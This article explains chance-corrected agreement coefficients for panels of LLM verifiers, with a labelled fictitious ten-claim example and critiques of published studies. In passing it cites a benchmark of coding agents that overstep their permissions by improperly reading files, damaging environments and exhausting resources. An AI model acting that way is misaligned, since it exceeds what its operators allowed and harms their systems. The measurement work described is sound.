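# Measuring agreement among several AI verifiers when some verdicts are missing or undecidable

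## Panels of AI verifiers and the verdicts they return

Inter-rater agreement is the degree to which several observers, judging the same things independently, reach the same judgement. Statisticians developed measures of it for human raters, such as clinicians making diagnoses or coders sorting texts into categories. Researchers now apply these measures to AI verifiers. A verifier is an AI model, usually a large language model (LLM), that judges whether an item, such as a factual claim, an exam answer or a block of code, meets a stated criterion. Its verdict is pass, fail or undecidable. A panel is the set of verifiers that judge the same items. Much of the literature calls verifiers "judges" and panels "juries".

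*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested twelve LLMs on citation checking. Each model received the same prompt and the same 1,119 bibliographic records, of which 513 were genuine and 606 had fabricated or altered details. For each record, a model could return valid, hallucinated or uncertain. The records are the items and the twelve models form a panel, although Kim and colleagues scored each model separately and did not pool the votes. One model wrongly flagged 5% of the genuine records and another flagged 70%, so an editor who relied on a single model would get very different results depending on which one it was.

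That spread is one reason to run several verifiers, and cost is another. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, proposed a panel of smaller models from different families in place of one large judge. Across six datasets, their panel outperformed the large judge, showed less bias towards any one model family and cost less than a seventh as much. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026), a study of juries that check database queries, also notes that evaluation by a single judge inherits that model's biases. Its committees accept a query only when every member agrees. Other panels take a majority vote, or an average if the verdicts are scores. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) defines a jury this way, with three or more judges.

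A panel also shows where verifiers differ, which a single verifier cannot do. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, point out that disagreement among judges can flag items that the grading criteria leave ambiguous, even when nobody knows the right answer. However, Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, observe that agreement among cheap models looks like redundancy but is informative only when the models' errors are sufficiently independent.

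### Undecidable, missing and unreadable

A panel's verdicts fit into a table with one row for each item and one column for each verifier. Ideally, every cell holds pass, fail or undecidable. In practice, some cells are empty and others hold text that no program can interpret. These cells and the undecidable verdicts often share one label, such as "uncertain" or "N/A".

An undecidable verdict is a rating. The verifier has processed the item and reports that it cannot be marked pass or fail, for instance because the supplied documents are not relevant to the claim. This verdict can be right or wrong, and two verifiers can agree on it. The term is unrelated to undecidability in logic. Rao and Callison-Burch use the label CANNOT_ASSESS for a judge's verdict that a submission contains too little information.

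A rating is missing when there is no usable verdict, for example because the operator never sent the item to that verifier, the call timed out, or the model refused. A refusal can look much like an undecidable verdict, but it carries no information about whether the evidence settles the item. Refusal rates can also vary widely between models. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) found that one judge declined a quarter of the items in a task built on medical literature, while another declined none on identical prompts. Refusals can also go unnoticed for a long time. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), on a Brazilian-Portuguese model, reports that an LLM judge refused to score two of six safety items whatever the candidate had answered. The category average was based on the other four items, with no indication of this in the report, and all eight earlier result files had the same gap.

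A verifier's output is unreadable when the program that collects verdicts cannot extract one from it. The rating is then missing, but it should have its own code because someone may still recover the verdict from the stored text. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) traces these failures to malformed JSON (the structured text format that many pipelines require), endless repetition that cuts the answer short, and refusals that break the expected format. It also describes output that is valid JSON but empty, so no error alerts the operator. Invalid JSON can be rare, however. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) studied one fixed judge that made 486,620 grading calls and found valid JSON in at least 99.99% of calls for every type of question.

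Mixing up the categories can change a result substantially. On a second set of 831 records, Kim and colleagues logged 21.7% of one model's verdicts as "uncertain", but these were failed calls to the model's interface, not deliberate abstentions. The model detected 81% of the hallucinated records when the failed calls were excluded and 64% when they were counted as "valid". On a further set of 448 newer records, calls failed for 151, including all 148 hallucinated ones, so no detection rate could be computed.

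### How seldom papers state what they did

Rao and Callison-Burch audited 24 papers on LLM judges and evaluators to see how they report agreement. Some papers excluded ties, invalid outputs, refusals and insufficient-information verdicts, while others counted them under a valid label. Almost none presented this handling as a deliberate choice. As an exception, the paper behind MT-Bench, a widely used test of chat models, reports agreement both with and without ties. RAGAS, a tool for evaluating answers based on retrieved documents, is more typical. Its prompts mention "insufficient information", but the paper does not report that outcome separately.

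The audit is good evidence that the habit exists, but weaker evidence of how common it is now. Its published table lists each paper's output scale and metrics but has no column for abstentions, so readers cannot count how many papers failed to address them. Of the 24 papers, 21 date from 2023 or 2024, and the audit classifies only two as primarily about ensembles of judges.

More recent practice looks mixed. Kim and colleagues set out their scoring conventions at length. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), on scoring student responses, states that its baseline counts a missing LLM rating as the lowest possible value, which in effect treats it as a fail. *VERITYGATE* (2026) also states a rule, but an ambiguous one. Three raters judged a sample of 25 items, and the text excludes every item that any rater marked UNCLEAR, "following standard practice". But the accompanying table drops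 UNCLEAR votes separately for each comparison, and its comparisons use between 21 and 25 items. Under the rule in the text, they would all use the same items.

### Ten claims and four verifiers

The following table illustrates such choices with a small example in which four verifiers each received ten claims. The data are fictitious and meant only to let readers check every calculation by hand.

| Claim | Pass | Fail | Undecidable | Missing | Matching pairs of verdicts |
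|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 of 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 of 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 of 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 of 6 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 of 6 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 6 |
| 7 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 of 6 |
| 8 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 of 6 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 of 6 |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 of 3 |
| Total | 27 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 42 of 57 |

One verifier timed out on claim 10, so 39 of the 40 cells hold a verdict. Of those verdicts, 35 are either a pass or a fail, and 27 are passes. A high share of passes is common when most of the checked work is sound.

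### Observed agreement

Any two verdicts on the same item either match or do not. Observed agreement, written Pₒ, is the share of such pairs that match. An item with n verdicts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If p of the verdicts are passes, f are fails and u are undecidable, the number of matching pairs is

[p(p − 1) + f(f − 1) + u(u − 1)] / 2.

On claim 5, the three passes form three matching pairs and the single fail mismatches each of them, so a three-to-one vote scores 3 of 6, or one half. The statistic depends only on whether labels match, not on which labels they are, so claims 8 and 9 also score 3 of 6, even though one verifier found claim 8 undecidable and three found claim 9 undecidable.

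Across the whole table, 42 of 57 pairs match, so Pₒ = 0.737. The timeout on claim 10 removes three pairs from the total rather than adding three mismatches. Averaging the ten claims' shares of matching pairs would give 0.717, because claim 10, with only three pairs, would count as much as a claim with six. Dropping claims 8 and 9 because they contain undecidable verdicts would give 36 of 45, or 0.80.

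### Correcting for chance

Some matches would occur even if the verdicts had nothing to do with the items. Two verifiers that each passed 90% of items at random would match on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 for the joint passes plus 0.1 × 0.1 for the joint fails). A chance-corrected coefficient therefore compares observed agreement with expected agreement, Pₑ, the share of matching pairs that a stated model of chance would produce:

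coefficient = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

The numerator is the observed agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. The coefficient is 1 when all pairs match, 0 when agreement equals the chance level, and negative when agreement is below that level. If Pₑ is 1, as happens under some models of chance when every verdict has the same label, the coefficient is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

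Rao and Callison-Burch work through an example with a human and an LLM judge, and the arithmetic is the same for two verifiers. Each judges 100 items. Both pass 40 items and both fail 30, so the observed agreement is Pₒ = 0.70. The first verifier passes 50 items and the second passes 60. If each kept its own pass rate but assigned its passes at random, they would both pass 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 of the items and both fail 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, so the agreement expected by chance is Pₑ = 0.50. The observed agreement is 20 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 50, which gives a coefficient of (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40.

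The value 0.40 depends on both the data and that model of chance. Suppose that the verifiers could also have returned undecidable, though neither did, and that the model of chance draws all three labels with equal probability. Expected agreement is then one third, and the coefficient rises to 0.55 even though the verdicts are the same. Coefficients such as Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha share the general form but differ in how they calculate its terms and in what data they accept.

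### Reliability of the panel, trust in the item

A team choosing a panel wants to know how reliable it is over a batch, meaning how consistently its members apply the criterion to items of this kind. An agreement coefficient helps with that, but it can't help someone decide whether to trust the verdict on a particular claim. Shuffling the rows of the ratings table leaves the coefficient unchanged, so it contains no information about which claim is which.

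A panel's overall agreement can differ sharply from its agreement on a single item. In *Fortunate Recall* (2026), a study of memory in language models, six models re-judged 100 verdicts and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.834, which is high by most conventions, yet they split three against three on one item. The study reports that tie separately, which seems right because readers could not have found it from the coefficient alone. Similarly, a low coefficient for the ten claims would not make the four passes on claim 1 suspect.

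Zhou and Lin make the same distinction for a different statistic, how often the members of a panel miss the same errors. They estimate it from claims already known to be false, and they stress that the result describes the panel and does not predict whether an individual item is safe.

The votes on an item carry information about that item, and rules for escalation (sending an item to a human reviewer instead of accepting the panel's verdict) often start from them. But verifiers can agree and still be wrong. For example, all four may have passed claim 1 for the same bad reason. A larger panel may also add less information than its size suggests. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that panels of 32 judges supplied only about two effective votes, on a measure based on whether each judge matched a reference label.

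## Agreement corrected for chance

Researchers who want a chance-corrected coefficient for more than two raters mainly choose among five: Fleiss' kappa, Conger's kappa, Krippendorff's alpha, Brennan and Prediger's S, and Gwet's AC1. All five have the form (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. They differ mostly in how they calculate Pₑ, and therefore in how much observed agreement scores zero. The choice of coefficient can determine whether agreement on the same verdicts looks poor or good. Kilem Gwet, who devised AC1, notes in *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings* that correcting for chance is often controversial, partly because statisticians disagree about what chance agreement is.

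### Five models of chance

Suppose that the verifiers choose among q labels, and that pₖ is the share of all their verdicts that carry label k.

Fleiss' kappa uses these pooled rates directly. Its expected agreement is the probability that two verdicts drawn at random from the whole pool match:

Pₑ = Σ pₖ²,

where Σ means the sum over all labels. It makes no difference which verifier gave which verdict.

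Conger's kappa keeps each verifier's own rates. If verifier g gives label k at the rate p(g,k), then

Pₑ = the average, over all pairs of verifiers g and h, of Σ p(g,k) × p(h,k).

With two raters, Conger's kappa is Cohen's kappa, which gave the value of 0.40 in the earlier example of 100 items. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* contrasts it with Scott's pi, the two-rater version of Fleiss' kappa. Cohen's formula allows the two raters to have different positive rates, while Scott's assumes they have the same rate. This matters when some verifiers are stricter than others, because a strict verifier and a lenient one agree by chance less often than two verifiers that both have their average rate. On a complete table, Conger's kappa is therefore never lower than Fleiss', and the two are equal when all verifiers use each label at the same rate as one another.

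Krippendorff's alpha usually appears as 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ the disagreement expected by chance. This is the general form rewritten. The model of chance is again a draw from the pool, but without putting the first verdict back. If nₖ of the n verdicts carry label k, then

Pₑ = Σ nₖ(nₖ − 1) / [n(n − 1)].

This finite-sample correction makes Pₑ slightly smaller than in Fleiss' kappa, and the difference disappears as the table grows. Alpha also weights each item in proportion to its number of verdicts, which affects the observed agreement when some verdicts are missing. Some versions of alpha treat certain mismatches as worse than others, but the nominal version treats them all alike.

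Brennan and Prediger's S assumes that guessers pick each of the q labels equally often, so the chance level is Pₑ = 1/q regardless of the verdicts. Gwet lists six sets of authors who arrived at this coefficient independently between 1945 and 1981 and gave it different names.

AC1 has the expected agreement

Pₑ = Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ) / (q − 1).

Gwet assumes that raters guess on only some items, and that when they guess, they match with probability 1/q. He estimates how often they guess from how evenly the verdicts are spread over the labels. The sum Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ) measures that spread, and dividing it by its maximum, 1 − 1/q, puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. Multiplying the result by 1/q gives the formula. A panel that almost always returns the same label therefore counts as one that rarely guesses.

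### The ten claims under each coefficient

The ten claims have three possible labels, so q is 3. Averaging each label's share over the claims gives rates of 0.692 for pass, 0.208 for fail and 0.100 for undecidable. The average share of matching pairs is 0.717.

| Coefficient | Observed agreement | Expected agreement | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.717 | 0.532 | 0.39 |
| Conger's kappa (for one possible set of voters) | 0.717 | 0.519 | 0.41 |
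| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.726 | 0.520 | 0.43 |
| Brennan and Prediger's S | 0.717 | 0.333 | 0.58 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.717 | 0.234 | 0.63 |

For Fleiss' kappa, the expected agreement is 0.692² + 0.208² + 0.100² = 0.532, so the coefficient is (0.717 − 0.532) / (1 − 0.532) = 0.39. For AC1, the expected agreement is (1 − 0.532) / 2 = 0.234, since Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ) equals 1 − Σ pₖ².

Alpha is higher than Fleiss' kappa for two reasons. Claim 10 has only three verdicts, so it carries 3/39 of the weight in alpha instead of the 1/10 it carries in kappa. Because agreement on that claim is low, reducing its weight raises the observed agreement to 0.726 and adds about 0.02 to the coefficient. The finite-sample correction adds nearly as much, because 39 verdicts is a small sample.

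Conger's kappa depends on which verifier cast which vote. The table of counts doesn't record this, so a team that stores only vote totals can't calculate the coefficient. The value of 0.41 assumes that verifier A was strict and returned a fail or undecidable verdict on every claim where any verifier did. In this assignment, verifier B also did so on claims 6 and 9 and verifier C on claim 9, all four failed claim 7, and verifier D timed out on claim 10. If the verifiers had been about equally strict, the value would be close to Fleiss' 0.39.

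The gap between 0.39 and 0.63 comes entirely from the model of chance, because Fleiss' kappa, S and AC1 start from the same observed agreement. The sum of squared rates in Fleiss' kappa is at least 1/q, and the expected agreement in AC1 is at most 1/q. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* gives this maximum expected agreement as 0.5, which is correct for two labels, but for three labels it is one third. The three coefficients are equal when every label is equally common or when agreement is perfect. Otherwise, AC1 is always the highest and Fleiss' kappa the lowest.

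### When one verdict is rare

Panels often check material that is mostly sound or mostly faulty. To see how this affects the coefficients, suppose two verifiers make errors independently, and each gives the right verdict on 90% of sound items and 90% of faulty items. On any item, both are right with probability 0.81 and both are wrong with probability 0.01, so they agree on 82% of items regardless of how many are faulty.

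The coefficients still change with the share of faulty items. If 5% are faulty, each verifier fails 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 14% of the batch. Kappa's expected agreement is then 0.14² + 0.86² = 0.759, and kappa is (0.82 − 0.759) / (1 − 0.759) = 0.25. The table below repeats the calculation for other shares.

| Faulty items | Agreement | Kappa | S | AC1 | Chance that the second verifier also fails an item the first has failed |
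|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 82% |
| 20% | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 65% |
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 50% |
| 5% | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 36% |
| 1% | 0.82 | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 17% |

Cohen's and Fleiss' kappa are identical here because the two verifiers have the same rates, and alpha is almost equal to them in a large batch. Researchers call the fall in kappa the prevalence paradox, or the kappa paradox, after work by Feinstein and Cicchetti in 1990.

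The fall in kappa reflects a real drop in how often a second verifier confirms a fail, as the last column shows. The second verifier usually confirms a fail when half the items are faulty, but it confirms only about one in three when 5% are faulty, because roughly two thirds of each verifier's fails are then false alarms. Kappa in this example is the share of the variation in verdicts that comes from real differences between items. When nearly all items are sound, the items differ little, so the verifiers' errors make up most of the variation.

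However, the verifiers are equally accurate in every row. A kappa of 0.25 therefore does not prove that they are inaccurate, and a difference in kappa between two batches may only reflect how many faulty items each contained.

*AdversaBench* (Khandelwal, 2026) reports an extreme case in which three LLM judges gave pass or fail verdicts on answers from a deliberately weak model attacked with misleading prompts. Fails made up 90% to 97% of each judge's verdicts. Pairs of judges agreed on 80% to 87% of answers, but Cohen's kappa was between −0.05 and −0.11. Khandelwal recommends treating such a kappa as a sign of skewed verdicts rather than as proof that the judges are independent.

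The study reports a sample of 45 prompts, but its percentages and kappas match a sample of 30, the size of its pilot. On 30 answers, the three judges passed one, three and three answers, and the pairwise figures imply that no two judges passed the same one. Recalculated on that basis, Fleiss' kappa for the panel is −0.08, S is 0.69 and AC1 is 0.82. The negative kappa reflects a real lack of overlap among the seven passes. But two independent judges that each passed 10% of 30 answers would both pass the same answer only 0.3 times on average, so a sample with so few passes can hardly distinguish independent judges from moderately consistent ones. Khandelwal's breakdown by task is more useful, showing that the panel split on a third of the instruction-following tasks and none of the reasoning tasks.

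Skew can also make an average kappa hard to interpret. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their permissions, compares an LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, with human annotators on four kinds of violation. Kappa was 0.85 for improperly reading files and 0.37 for breaching instructions, but −0.01 for damaging the environment and −0.02 for exhausting resources. The study attributes the last two figures mainly to the rarity of those violations. The four kappas average 0.30, which doesn't describe the judge's performance on any one kind of violation.

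A rise in raw agreement can likewise come from skew. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) measured agreement among LLM judges that evaluate how AI agents use software tools. When the judges saw the correct answer, pairs agreed on 79.1% of verdicts on average, with a mean kappa of 0.42. Without the correct answer, agreement rose to 92.6% and kappa to 0.56. The paper attributes the higher agreement to the prompt, which pushed the judges towards fewer distinct verdicts, rather than to real consensus. The averages imply that the agreement expected by chance rose from roughly 64% to 83%, which would have raised raw agreement to about 90% even if kappa had stayed at 0.42.

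A low kappa can come from real disagreement as well as from skew. In the same study, a judge called Prometheus-2 had kappas of 0.01 to 0.07 with the other judges, and it matched them on only 42% to 52% of verdicts, which shows that the judges really differ. Readers need both kappa and raw agreement to tell the two cases apart.

### An option that no verifier uses

As the earlier example of 100 items showed, a coefficient can rise when the verifiers are offered an "undecidable" option that neither uses. S and AC1 rise because they depend on q, the number of labels on offer. For the two verifiers above, in a batch with half the items faulty, the unused option lifts S from 0.64 to 0.73 and AC1 from 0.64 to 0.76. For the ten claims, an unused fourth label would lift S from 0.58 to 0.62 and AC1 from 0.63 to 0.66. Fleiss' kappa and alpha don't change, because a label with no verdicts adds nothing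 to their sums.

Critics of S have long objected that a researcher could inflate it by adding dummy categories. Gwet calls the objection unfounded and regards the practice as malpractice, a "behavioral problem" that no statistic should have to fix. That answers the charge of cheating, but with panels of AI verifiers, S can be inflated without any misconduct. An operator may include an "undecidable" category because some items can't be settled, then run a batch in which every item can be. A second operator who runs the same panel on that batch without the category will report a lower S for identical verdicts.

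Some credit is arguably justified because agreement is harder to reach by guessing among three options than between two, but only if a guessing verifier would actually use the third option. Anyone who reports S or AC1 should therefore state q and whether it counts the labels in the prompt or the labels that appeared in the data.

### Coefficients that coincide on two labels

When verdicts are only pass or fail, many of the available coefficients are the same number, or nearly so. For a complete table of N items and R raters, Rao and Callison-Burch give the exact relation

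alpha = kappa + (1 − kappa) / (N × R),

where kappa is Fleiss' kappa. With 100 items, three raters and a kappa of 0.6, alpha is higher by about 0.0013, which is too little to show in most published figures. Reporting both adds no evidence.

Rao and Callison-Burch present this relation for binary data, but its derivation does not depend on the number of labels. It also holds for three labels if the table is complete and all mismatches count equally. The first nine of the ten claims have 36 verdicts in total, with none missing. Their Fleiss' kappa is 0.485 and alpha is 0.499. The difference is (1 − 0.485) / 36.

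For two raters with binary verdicts, Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's tau-b correlations all equal phi, a measure of association for two-by-two tables. So does the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is popular in machine learning. Reporting more than one of them therefore adds no information. For a panel, the average of phi over all pairs equals Fleiss' kappa if every verifier has the same pass rate. With three labels, the correlations no longer coincide, because the analyst has to give "undecidable" a numerical value.

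Cohen's kappa and phi have the same numerator up to a constant factor, but different denominators. If the two verifiers fail items at rates a and b, the ratio is

kappa / phi = 2√[a(1 − a) × b(1 − b)] / [a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)].

The ratio is 1 when a and b are equal and falls as they move apart, so the gap between kappa and phi measures how much the two verifiers differ in strictness. In the earlier example, where the verifiers passed 50% and 60% of items, kappa is 0.400 and phi is 0.408. If one verifier instead fails 10 of 100 items and the other fails the same 10 and 30 more, kappa is 0.29 and phi is 0.41. The gap is wider because the verifiers differ more in strictness, but one needs their pass rates to tell which is stricter.

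For two labels, S simplifies to 2Pₒ − 1, so it only rescales raw agreement and adds no information. Gwet notes that it is identical to PABAK, the "prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa" of medical research. The adjustment removes the label rates from the formula altogether, although the name might suggest a refinement of kappa.

### The dispute over AC1

Gwet's case for AC1 starts from the prevalence paradox. Two clinicians who agree on nearly every patient can have a kappa near zero if the disease is rare. He attributes the low value to a defect in Cohen's formula rather than to the clinicians. In his chart of coefficients, he describes those of Cohen, Scott, Fleiss and Conger as "exposed to severe paradoxes" and AC1 as more resistant to them. He gives S the same rating as AC1 but says he prefers AC1.

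This reflects a different view of chance. For Gwet, raters agree by chance when their verdicts don't come from properly applying the rating method to the item. A verifier that reads every item and passes 95% of them because 95% are sound is not guessing. Yet kappa is zero when agreement only matches what random verdicts with the same pass rates would produce, so it gives little credit for agreement on common, easy items.

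One objection to AC1 is that it doesn't measure agreement beyond chance. With two labels, its expected agreement is 2p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. This is the probability that two random verdicts differ, whereas kappa uses the probability that they match. As one label comes to dominate, AC1's expected agreement shrinks towards zero, and the coefficient approaches raw agreement.

Suppose two verifiers never read the items, and each passes 95% of them at random. They agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of items. Kappa is 0 because their verdicts are unrelated, but S is 0.81 and AC1 is (0.905 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) = 0.90. Gwet's estimate of guessing uses only the pooled rates, so it can be the same for a panel that guesses "pass" nearly every time and a careful panel that judges mostly sound work.

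This seems a serious objection for AI verifiers, because a team would want an agreement statistic to reveal a model that passes almost everything regardless of content. AC1 can still usefully describe how uniform the verdicts are. But it can't show that verifiers respond to the items, so a high AC1 should not replace a low kappa.

Researchers also overstate AC1's advantages. *A validation study of the 30-day questionnaire*, on a Norwegian register of tonsil surgery, states that unbalanced prevalence does not affect AC1, but in the example of the two verifiers, AC1 rose from 0.64 to 0.76 as faulty items became rarer. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* states more modestly that AC1 is less sensitive to skew than kappa. It also warns that AC1 and kappa values cannot be compared, so the usual verbal labels for kappa don't apply to AC1. *Intra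 and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, however, applied the same 0.80 threshold for "excellent" agreement to both coefficients.

For complete binary data, there is a simple way to move between the two. If D is 2p(1 − p), then

AC1 = 1 − (1 − kappa) × D / (1 − D),

where kappa is Fleiss' kappa. When the labels are evenly split, D is 0.5 and the coefficients are equal. They separate as D falls.

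AC1 and Fleiss' kappa can differ widely on the same ratings. In *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether AI agents know when not to act, three human annotators checked 100 sampled test cases. They judged 96%, 94% and 98% of them well designed, and the paper describes their agreement as high. Ratings this skewed guarantee high raw agreement. Even if no two annotators had rejected the same case, pairs of them would have agreed on 92% of cases on average. AC1 would then be 0.91 and Fleiss' kappa −0.04.

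AC1 alone doesn't show how large this difference is. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three human reviewers check an automated analysis of software, with 17,428 judgments in all, and reported their agreement as an AC1 of 0.91 to 0.99. If such judgments are binary, an AC1 of 0.91 corresponds to a kappa of 0.91 when the labels are evenly split, 0.59 when the less common label makes up 10% of judgments, and 0.14 when it makes up 5%. The reviewers may well have been highly consistent, but AC1 can't establish that without knowing how often each label was used.

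A study of legal search supports Gwet's side more directly, though only weakly. In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues (2025) compared how six LLM judges and human raters scored, from 1 to 4, the relevance of passages retrieved for 117 queries from legal professionals. They conclude that alpha can mislead when ratings are skewed, and they recommend AC2, a version of AC1 that gives partial credit for near misses.

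The results don't show this clearly. For GPT-4o, alpha was 0.70, while AC2 was 0.63 with one partial-credit scheme and 0.78 with another. Alpha was higher than the first version of AC2 for five of the six judges and lower than the second for all six. So the partial-credit scheme mattered at least as much as the choice between alpha and AC2. The published comparison also covers only search relevance, although the most skewed ratings in the study were for hallucinations.

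The theoretical explanation is also flawed. According to an appendix, AC2 stays stable because it divides by a term proportional to 1 − Σ pₖ². But 1 − Σ pₖ² is the denominator of Fleiss' kappa and, apart from the finite-sample correction, of nominal alpha, and its shrinkage causes the paradox. In AC1, the expected agreement is this quantity divided by q − 1, and the denominator is 1 minus the expected agreement.

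The dispute matters much less if a team publishes the observed agreement and the rate of each label. Readers can then calculate Fleiss' kappa, S and AC1 for a complete table, and alpha too if they know the number of verdicts. If the team can report only one coefficient, alpha or Fleiss' kappa is the safer choice, because random verdicts give a value close to zero whatever the pass rate.

### Exact agreement and kappa for 21 judges

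The largest recent comparison of raw and corrected agreement is *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026). In March and April 2026, they ran 21 LLM judges from nine providers on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgments. MT-Bench supplied 2,391 comparisons between two answers, which human experts had labelled as a win for A, a win for B or a tie. JudgeBench supplied 350 items with objectively correct labels, and RewardBench supplied 2,981 pairs in which one answer was known to be better. The study measures how far each judge agrees with the benchmark's labels, not with the other judges, so its results are better evidence about how the coefficients behave than about panels of judges.

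On MT-Bench, each judge's exact agreement was 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points higher than its kappa. The average gap was 38.6 points, compared with about 24 on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench. Norman and colleagues call this "kappa deflation" and attribute it to the correction for chance. They conclude that 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48.

Chance correction can't account for the whole gap. The difference between agreement and kappa is always

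Pₒ − kappa = (1 − Pₒ) × Pₑ / (1 − Pₑ).

Norman and colleagues put the expected agreement on MT-Bench at about one third, because its three labels are roughly balanced. At 85% agreement, kappa should then be 0.775, which is 7.5 points below the raw agreement. But the published figures for the best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, are 84.9% agreement and a kappa of 0.51. These figures imply an expected agreement of 0.69, far above what three balanced labels produce.

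The likely explanation is how the study treats ties. Its exact agreement excludes comparisons that the humans called a tie, while its kappa seems to include them. If the agreement expected by chance is about one third, a kappa of 0.51 implies that Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the human label on roughly 67% of all comparisons. About half of the 34-point gap would then come from excluding ties and half from the correction for chance.

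Excluding ties is an established option on this benchmark. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which introduced the benchmark, defines agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen judges agree on a randomly chosen question. That probability depends on which questions are kept.

*Rating Roulette* (2025), an earlier study, may contain a similar mixture. It reports that on MT-Bench, human judges had an accuracy of 0.827 and an alpha of 0.478 with one another, while GPT-4 had 0.671 and 0.396 with the humans. The paper takes the gap between accuracy and alpha as a sign that chance inflates accuracy. But the human figures imply a chance agreement of about 0.67, and the GPT-4 figures imply about 0.46. Such different chance levels on the same benchmark suggest that the accuracies and alphas were not all computed from the same comparisons.

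RewardBench is easier to interpret because it has no ties. With two balanced labels, the gap should equal the judge's error rate. Gemini 3.1 Pro was wrong on 4.4% of pairs and had a gap of 5.9 points. Mixtral 8x22B was wrong on 14.8% and had a gap of 17.3 points. The gaps are close to the error rates, which shows that the correction lowers weak judges' scores more than strong judges' scores. The gap therefore depends on the judge as well as on the benchmark, contrary to what Norman and colleagues suggest.

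The same benchmark also provides an example of the prevalence effect. Its standard loading script always puts the better answer in position A, so the correct label is the same for every pair. Norman and colleagues explain that kappa is then 0 for every judge, even one that nearly always picks the better answer. After they shuffled the positions, the 21 judges' kappas ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

The study reports alpha beside Cohen's kappa. The two are identical to three decimal places for every judge on RewardBench, but alpha is 0.005 to 0.020 lower on MT-Bench. With more than 2,000 items, the finite-sample correction is negligible, so the difference must come from alpha's pooled rates. This difference indicates that the judges and the human experts used A, B and tie at somewhat different rates.

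A high coefficient can also reflect a shared or repeated bias. Norman and colleagues ran judges several times on the same items and calculated alpha across the runs. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992, almost perfect self-agreement. Yet it strongly favoured one answer position, with its share of choices for A 19 percentage points away from 50%, and its kappa with the correct labels on JudgeBench was only 0.29. Chance correction removes the agreement that random verdicts would produce, but a verifier that makes the same mistake every time still gets a high coefficient.

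Norman and colleagues recommend reporting kappa or alpha as the main figure and testing judges on at least two benchmarks with different kinds of labels. Their results support the second recommendation. The judges' kappas spanned 13.5 points on MT-Bench but 60.4 points on JudgeBench, and Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench.

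## Missing ratings

An agreement coefficient describes the verdicts a panel returned, but a team usually wants to know how much the panel would have agreed if every verifier had answered. The difference between the two depends on why ratings are missing and how the analyst treats the gaps. On the ten claims, one timeout can raise Krippendorff's alpha from 0.43 to 0.50 under the most common treatment.

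### Why ratings go missing

Statisticians distinguish three mechanisms, which Warrens, de Raadt and colleagues (2025), in *Weighted Kappa for Interobserver Agreement and Missing Data*, define for agreement studies.

Ratings are missing completely at random when the chance of a gap is unrelated to anything in the data. An outage at a model's provider can cause such gaps, because it interrupts whichever calls are running. But if the operator sent the items sorted by topic, the outage may remove the ratings for one topic only.

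Ratings are missing at random when the chance of a gap depends only on things the operator has recorded. Despite the name, the gaps can follow a strong pattern. For example, a verifier with a length limit may fail more often on long items. If the operator knows each item's length, and failures don't depend on the verdict among items of similar length, then the rated items are representative of the unrated items of similar length. If the limit blocks every item above a certain length, there are no rated items of that length to represent the missing ones.

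Ratings are missing not at random when the chance that a verdict is missing depends on what it would have been, even after accounting for all the recorded data. Refusals on sensitive items are a likely case, because a model may refuse most often on items it would otherwise have marked as a fail. In Kim and colleagues' set of 448 citation records, for example, nearly all the failed calls were on hallucinated records.

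An operator can test whether gaps are completely random by comparing their frequency across lengths, topics and the other verifiers' verdicts. These comparisons can't distinguish between the other two mechanisms, which differ only in whether gaps depend on the missing verdicts themselves. With AI verifiers, the operator can try to recover some of those verdicts by repeating calls that timed out or raising the length limit, though repeating a refused call may only produce another refusal.

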